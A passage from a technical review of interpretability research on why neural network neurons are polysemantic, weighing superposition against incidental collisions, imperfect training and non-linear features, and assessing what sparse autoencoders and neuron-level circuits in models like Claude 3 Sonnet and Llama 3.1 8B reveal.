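Chan makes a similar argument about sparsity. If two features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, they are active together on one input in 10,000. The incentive to separate them is so small that regularisation or noise in the training updates may outweigh it. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper by Lecomte et al., identifies noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. It presents the incidental account as compatible with superposition, so both could operate in one network.

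The missing ReLU in the hidden layer is a more serious limitation when applying the result to ordinary neurons. A shared neuron in this model goes to about $+1$ for one feature and $-1$ for the other. A ReLU would turn the $-1$ into 0, erasing the second feature. This type of collision therefore can't explain a ReLU neuron that responds positively to two unrelated things.

In his own toy experiments, Chan trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to compute either the absolute values of sparse inputs or the ANDs of pairs of Boolean inputs. In both tasks, the best solution had zero loss and features aligned with neurons. But under many training settings, the networks consistently got stuck at a low but nonzero loss, even with large batches and different optimisers. When Chan made them much wider, they consistently reached zero loss, though their neurons stayed polysemantic.

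It is easy to see how a network with spare neurons can mix its inputs without any error. For two inputs, let $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1 - x_2$. As in the product example, one pair of neurons can supply $u$ and another pair can supply $v$. Since $|x_1| = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) - x_1$,

$$|x_1| = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(u + v),$$

and a similar formula gives $|x_2|$. This takes six neurons, four of which respond to both inputs, whereas four neurons with one input each would be enough. Once the loss is zero, nothing in it favours the tidier solution.

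Chan suspects that the initial weights and the biases of standard optimisers are part of the explanation. He considers imperfect training one of the most likely alternatives to superposition as a cause of polysemantic neurons in real networks. He reports his checks only in a footnote, without numbers, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments of Lecomte and colleagues, although his networks are more realistic in this respect.

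### Whether a collision is superposition

Chan lists imperfect training under "non-neuron aligned orthogonal features", but the collisions that Lecomte and colleagues found don't fit this description. The two features in each collision lie exactly on a neuron's axis, and their directions are opposite rather than orthogonal. Because they share a single line, no rotation or other linear map can separate them.

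Whether they are in superposition depends on the definition. Chan's requires more features than dimensions, so 256 features in 4,096 dimensions are clearly not in superposition. The definition that Shi and colleagues take from Prieto and colleagues instead requires that features overlap and can be recovered accurately. The colliding pair meets both conditions if its features rarely occur together, like the two sparse features stored in one number. Prieto and colleagues state their definition for layers with fewer dimensions than features, but Shi and colleagues note that both conditions can also hold for a set with no more features than dimensions.

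The formal test of Elhage and colleagues, whether $W^\top W$ is invertible, also counts the collision as superposition, because opposite columns are linearly dependent. Yet they also write that superposition simply means having more features than dimensions. Their two statements disagree about this case:

| Arrangement | More features than dimensions | $W^\top W$ not invertible | Overlap and recovery |
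|---|---|---|---|
| Two features rotated by 45 degrees | No | No | No |
| Directions $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ | No | No | Yes |
| Opposite pair on one neuron of a wide layer | No | Yes | Yes, if rarely active together |
| Five features in two dimensions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if sparse enough |

The effect of widening a layer depends on why its neurons are polysemantic. If the layer lacks room, 256 neurons are enough to give 256 features one each. If the cause is incidental collisions, widening the layer only makes them rarer, in proportion to $1/d$. By the formula above, the layer needs more than 16,384 neurons before the expected number of collisions for 256 features falls below one. For incidental collisions, changing the initial weights or the penalty might work better than adding neurons.

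Methods that find at most $d$ directions can recover the rotated features but not the colliding ones, even though neither case has more features than dimensions. Separating the colliding features requires a method that can treat the two ends of one axis as different features, such as a sparse autoencoder with ReLU latents.

Chan was asking why neurons are polysemantic, and his count suits that question because a collision in a wide layer has nothing to do with a shortage of dimensions. Overlap is more informative for someone choosing a method to recover the features. An opposite pair in a trained network looks the same whether a shortage of dimensions or the initial weights produced it.

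### The dispute over compressed computation

Three papers on one toy network, all co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim, show that a low loss can mislead in a similar way. In the first, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 sparse features $x_i$. A connection that bypassed the neurons supplied the $x_i$ term, so the neurons seemed to need to compute only the 100 ReLUs.

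An obvious solution is to compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the rest. An active feature's strength is uniform between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives a mean squared error of 1/6. The average over all features is 1/12, about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" and considered it very similar to computation in superposition. But they suspected that their network's solution depended less on sparsity than expected, in which case the two might be subtly different.

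*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, by Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, found a flaw in the set-up. The 100 features entered the network along fixed random directions $e_1, \dots, e_{100}$ in a 1,000-dimensional space. That is plenty of room, but random directions still overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03. The bypass therefore supplied $x_i$ plus a little of every other feature. To hit the target, the neurons had to produce

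$$\text{ReLU}(x_i) - \sum_{j \ne i} (e_i \cdot e_j)\,x_j.$$

Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the second term, the unintended mixture. For networks trained on sparse inputs, the advantage grew with the size of the mixture, up to a point, and vanished without it. To test whether the mixture only helped training find a good solution, they also took a network trained with it and continued training without it. The loss went straight back to that of the obvious solution.

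The "probably" in the title is fair, because weights built by hand from the mixture alone reproduced the general pattern but not the full advantage, and the paper doesn't explain the complete mechanism. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the bypass and changed the loss. With squared error, the network still computed half of the ReLUs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. The fourth power gives more weight to the large errors that come from ignoring a feature completely, relative to small errors on many features. For example, one error of 1 has the same total squared error as four errors of 0.5, but four times their total fourth power. Every exponent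 they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

They then worked out how the new network did it. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights come close to inverting the input weights. To test this account, they moved the activations one feature produced onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the network's strongest output was then the second feature. A simplified network with the same sets, but only three adjustable numbers, had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained one. The obvious solution's loss was about 28 times as large.

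This is much better evidence than a low loss alone. The network computes 100 functions with 50 polysemantic neurons, using a code that resembles the random subsets in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. But its outputs systematically fall short of the true values, and the task is simpler than computing the pairwise ANDs in that construction.

The comparison also shows that the result depends heavily on the loss. With the same features, sparsity and number of neurons, training produced 50 neurons with one feature each under squared error, and 50 neurons shared by multiple features under every higher exponent tried. Language models are usually trained with a different loss, based on the probability they assign to the next word. Toy networks can show that superposition, merged features and chance collisions each produce polysemantic neurons under known conditions, but estimating how much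 each contributes in a language model would require knowing the model's features and how often they co-occur. Even the formula $n^2/4d$ requires a value for $n$ and applies only if $n$ is no larger than $d$.

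## What sparse autoencoders and full-size models show

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's features, so they have to estimate them from its activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been the most prominent tool for this in recent years.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ of width $d$ into $m$ latent activations, where the researcher chooses $m$ and usually makes it much larger than $d$:

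$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(u_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up one learned direction $v_i$ for each active latent:

$$\hat h = c + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_m v_m.$$

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Their loss was

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|v_i\|.$$

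The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, which discourages having many active latents. Without the factor $\|v_i\|$, training could shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen every $v_i$, which would lower the penalty but leave $\hat h$ unchanged.

This design builds in three assumptions from the superposition hypothesis: that features are linear (the decoder adds up directions), that they are sparse (the penalty), and that they can outnumber the dimensions ($m$ is set above $d$). Training an SAE doesn't test these assumptions because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the SAE can still return a reconstruction when the features violate them.

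### Which cause a method can address

Each cause of polysemanticity calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | What would help | What an SAE could do |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal features that don't line up with neurons | A rotation of the axes | Find the features, with latents to spare |
| Superposition | A dictionary with more directions than dimensions | Find the features if they are sparse enough |
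| Non-linear features | Something other than a linear dictionary | Approximate one feature with several latents |
| Concepts unfamiliar to the researcher | Better labels | Find a direction, but not explain it |

Chan warns that proposals to "solve superposition" almost always address one of the easier rows. Much of disentangled representation learning, for example, would help only with the first row. As far as he knew, all work in that field assumes there are few underlying factors, though he had taken only a shallow look at the literature.

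SAEs can find interpretable latents whether or not a layer has superposition, so finding such latents doesn't show whether superposition is present.

### Gated SAEs and small interference

The L1 penalty has a side effect. Suppose one latent with a direction of length 1 has to reconstruct a feature of strength $a$. Training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the minimum is at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

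With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 gets a latent activation of 0.8. This systematic underestimate is known as shrinkage.

In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A Gated SAE computes which latents are active separately from how strongly they are active, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first computation. In tests on models up to Gemma 7B, Gated SAEs used about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to reconstruct activations about equally well.

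Chan's interpretation of this result differed from the original one. A Gated SAE can set small activations to zero without reducing large ones, which an ordinary ReLU can't do. For example, a ReLU with a bias of −0.2 removes interference of 0.2 but also reduces a feature of strength 1 to 0.8. To Chan, the advantage of Gated SAEs suggested that real networks do ignore small interference, and that the toy model of Elhage and colleagues probably shouldn't penalise it.

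The explanation in the abstract of *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* is that the L1 penalty introduces several biases, including shrinkage. According to Shi and colleagues, an ablation showed that most of the improvement came from better directions and only a small part from removing shrinkage. This is consistent with Chan's explanation but doesn't favour it, because the penalty can also distort the directions.

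Later work is consistent with Chan's reading but doesn't confirm it. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold and set activations below it to zero. Google DeepMind used them for Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs. But a threshold that helps researchers interpret a layer's activations doesn't show how the network's next layer uses them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that an SAE's encoder should resemble operations available to the network, but Shi and colleagues note that Rajamanoharan's team left this argument to be tested empirically. Chan's criticism of the toy model may well be right, but Gated SAEs are weak evidence for it.

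### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Changing the activations of some latents changed the model's output in ways that matched those latents' apparent meanings.

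Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves the largest with about 12 million live latents.

If each of these latents were a separate feature, the features would almost certainly outnumber the layer's dimensions. But the researchers chose the number of latents, and several latents can cover one feature. Shi and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues in which latents from one SAE broke down into latents from an SAE of a different size. They also cite a warning in the Gemma Scope release that even finding 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features. Anthropic did not publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't work out how much duplication it would take to bring the number of distinct features below the number of dimensions.

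In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite the recovery of millions of features as evidence that activations hold more meaning along directions than along neurons.

A 2023 study of the Pythia language models by Gurnee and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, provides a more direct clue. In early layers, single neurons responded to a compound word but also to unrelated word sequences. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from the other word combinations. Superposition predicts this pattern, but a modest number of features at an angle to the neuron axes could also produce it. Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the features outnumbered the neurons.

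### SAEs with random parts

Another way to judge SAEs is to check whether their scores depend on what they have learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data in which superposition was certain. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents.

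When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common features. An SAE can therefore fail on a layer that has superposition, and it can also succeed on one that doesn't.

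Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one control, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These constrained SAEs scored close to fully trained ones:

| Test | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of a language model's predictions from written descriptions of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
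| Accuracy of identifying a concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The constraint is looser than a cosine of 0.8 may sound. It lets a latent turn by about 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a feature can still reach an overlap of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this layer typically overlap by about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. These scores are well above what one might expect from random directions, but clearly below those of trained SAEs.

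Shi and colleagues add further qualifications. The rest of each constrained SAE was still trained. In two other layers, one of them in a larger model, both kinds of SAE scored near 0.5 on changing facts, so the comparison on that task is informative only for layer 12. The advantage of trained SAEs at identifying concepts grew to between 3.0% and 7.9% of their score when the test used five latents instead of one. Makelov and colleagues also found that frozen decoders did markedly worse than trained ones at controlling how GPT-2 small chooses between names in a sentence. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

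A more drastic control randomises the language model itself. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes whose weights they randomised in several ways. In many settings, the interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. A random model has learned nothing, so its interpretable latents must come from patterns in the text and how the random weights mix them.

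Tests with a more specific target do detect learning. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs on a model trained to predict chess moves scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a random model of the same design. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to read a named property from the activations, scored 0.98 on the trained model. The SAEs therefore found information the model had learned, but less than the probes did. None of these controls measures whether features outnumber dimensions.

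### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

If superposition made neurons hopeless as units of analysis, explanations built from neurons should be much larger than those built from SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour, in a subject-verb agreement task. For example, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is".

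They tested whether replacing everything outside a circuit with its average activation preserved the model's preference for the correct verb, and whether replacing the circuit itself removed that preference. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly, making them about as small as circuits built from SAE latents.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than SAEs partly because they measured a layer's output after it had mixed the neurons together, and that output has no privileged basis. Measuring the neurons directly, just after their nonlinearity, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

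Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 influential neurons, and they sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but for other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

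These results show that neurons can be useful units, but not that each has only one meaning. For example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". A circuit for a narrow task can also be small despite superposition, because the task involves few features. This would be true in the small network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied, where each feature used only a handful of neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

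Training can also make neurons easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits they found often contained neurons that matched natural concepts. This suggests that polysemanticity depends partly on how a model is trained, but it doesn't show which cause of polysemanticity the restriction removed.

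### Features that are not single directions

Chan's main evidence for non-linear features was an experiment by Black and colleagues on the image classifier InceptionV1. If a feature's direction determines its meaning and its length determines only its strength, multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number shouldn't change what they represent. In the experiment, this scaling changed the label of one image from "cougar" to "fire screen".

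This is weak evidence. Chan noted that the result may not apply to modern language models, which normalise the size of their activations. Scaling also increases interference. If the next layer ignores anything below 0.5, tripling the activations raises interference from a harmless 0.2 to 0.6, so the label could change even if every feature were linear.

Engels and colleagues (2025) provided stronger evidence from language models, which Shi and colleagues summarise. They found that models arrange days, months and years in circles within two-dimensional subspaces. For the days of the week, such a circle puts day $k$ at

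$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Replacing the activations in these subspaces changed the models' answers on two tasks, so the models used the information there.

Such a circle involves superposition if "is Monday", "is Tuesday" and so on count as seven separate features, since they share two dimensions, but not if "day of the week" counts as a single two-dimensional feature. Shi and colleagues call the interpretation contested, because correlated one-dimensional features can also form a circle when a network compresses them, as the months did in the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues.

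A 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues found that a model represents a count of characters along a curve, and that SAE latents split this curve into pieces. Someone who counted each latent as a feature would find many features where there may be only one.

What SAEs fail to reconstruct might also contain something other than sparse linear features. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

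$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}.$$

This gives about 22% at a million latents and never less than 18.6%, however large the SAE. But the 18.6% limit is an extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues caution that it may not apply to other ways of recovering features.

There is also plenty of evidence that many features are linear. Chan points to the success of linear probes and of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Barez and colleagues cite the same evidence for the weak linear hypothesis, that some concepts have linear representations, but doubt the strong version, that all do.

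Shi and colleagues point out that superposition needs only the weak version. But probes and steering test only whether features are linear, not whether there are more features than dimensions. Both would also work on a network with ten orthogonal features and 10,000 neurons.

### The verdicts of two 2026 surveys

A September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues lists rotated features, redundancy from noise in training, and a shortage of dimensions as competing explanations of polysemanticity. No one has yet measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

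In November 2026, Barez and colleagues concluded that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". They argue that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition, and that polysemantic neurons can have other causes, such as the chance collisions Lecomte and colleagues studied.

They define the superposition hypothesis as the claim that models encode many more features than they have dimensions, whereas Chan's definition also includes the claim that this explains polysemantic neurons. When they introduce polysemanticity, they say it occurs "due to representational constraints and superposition", but they later describe this explanation as unproven.
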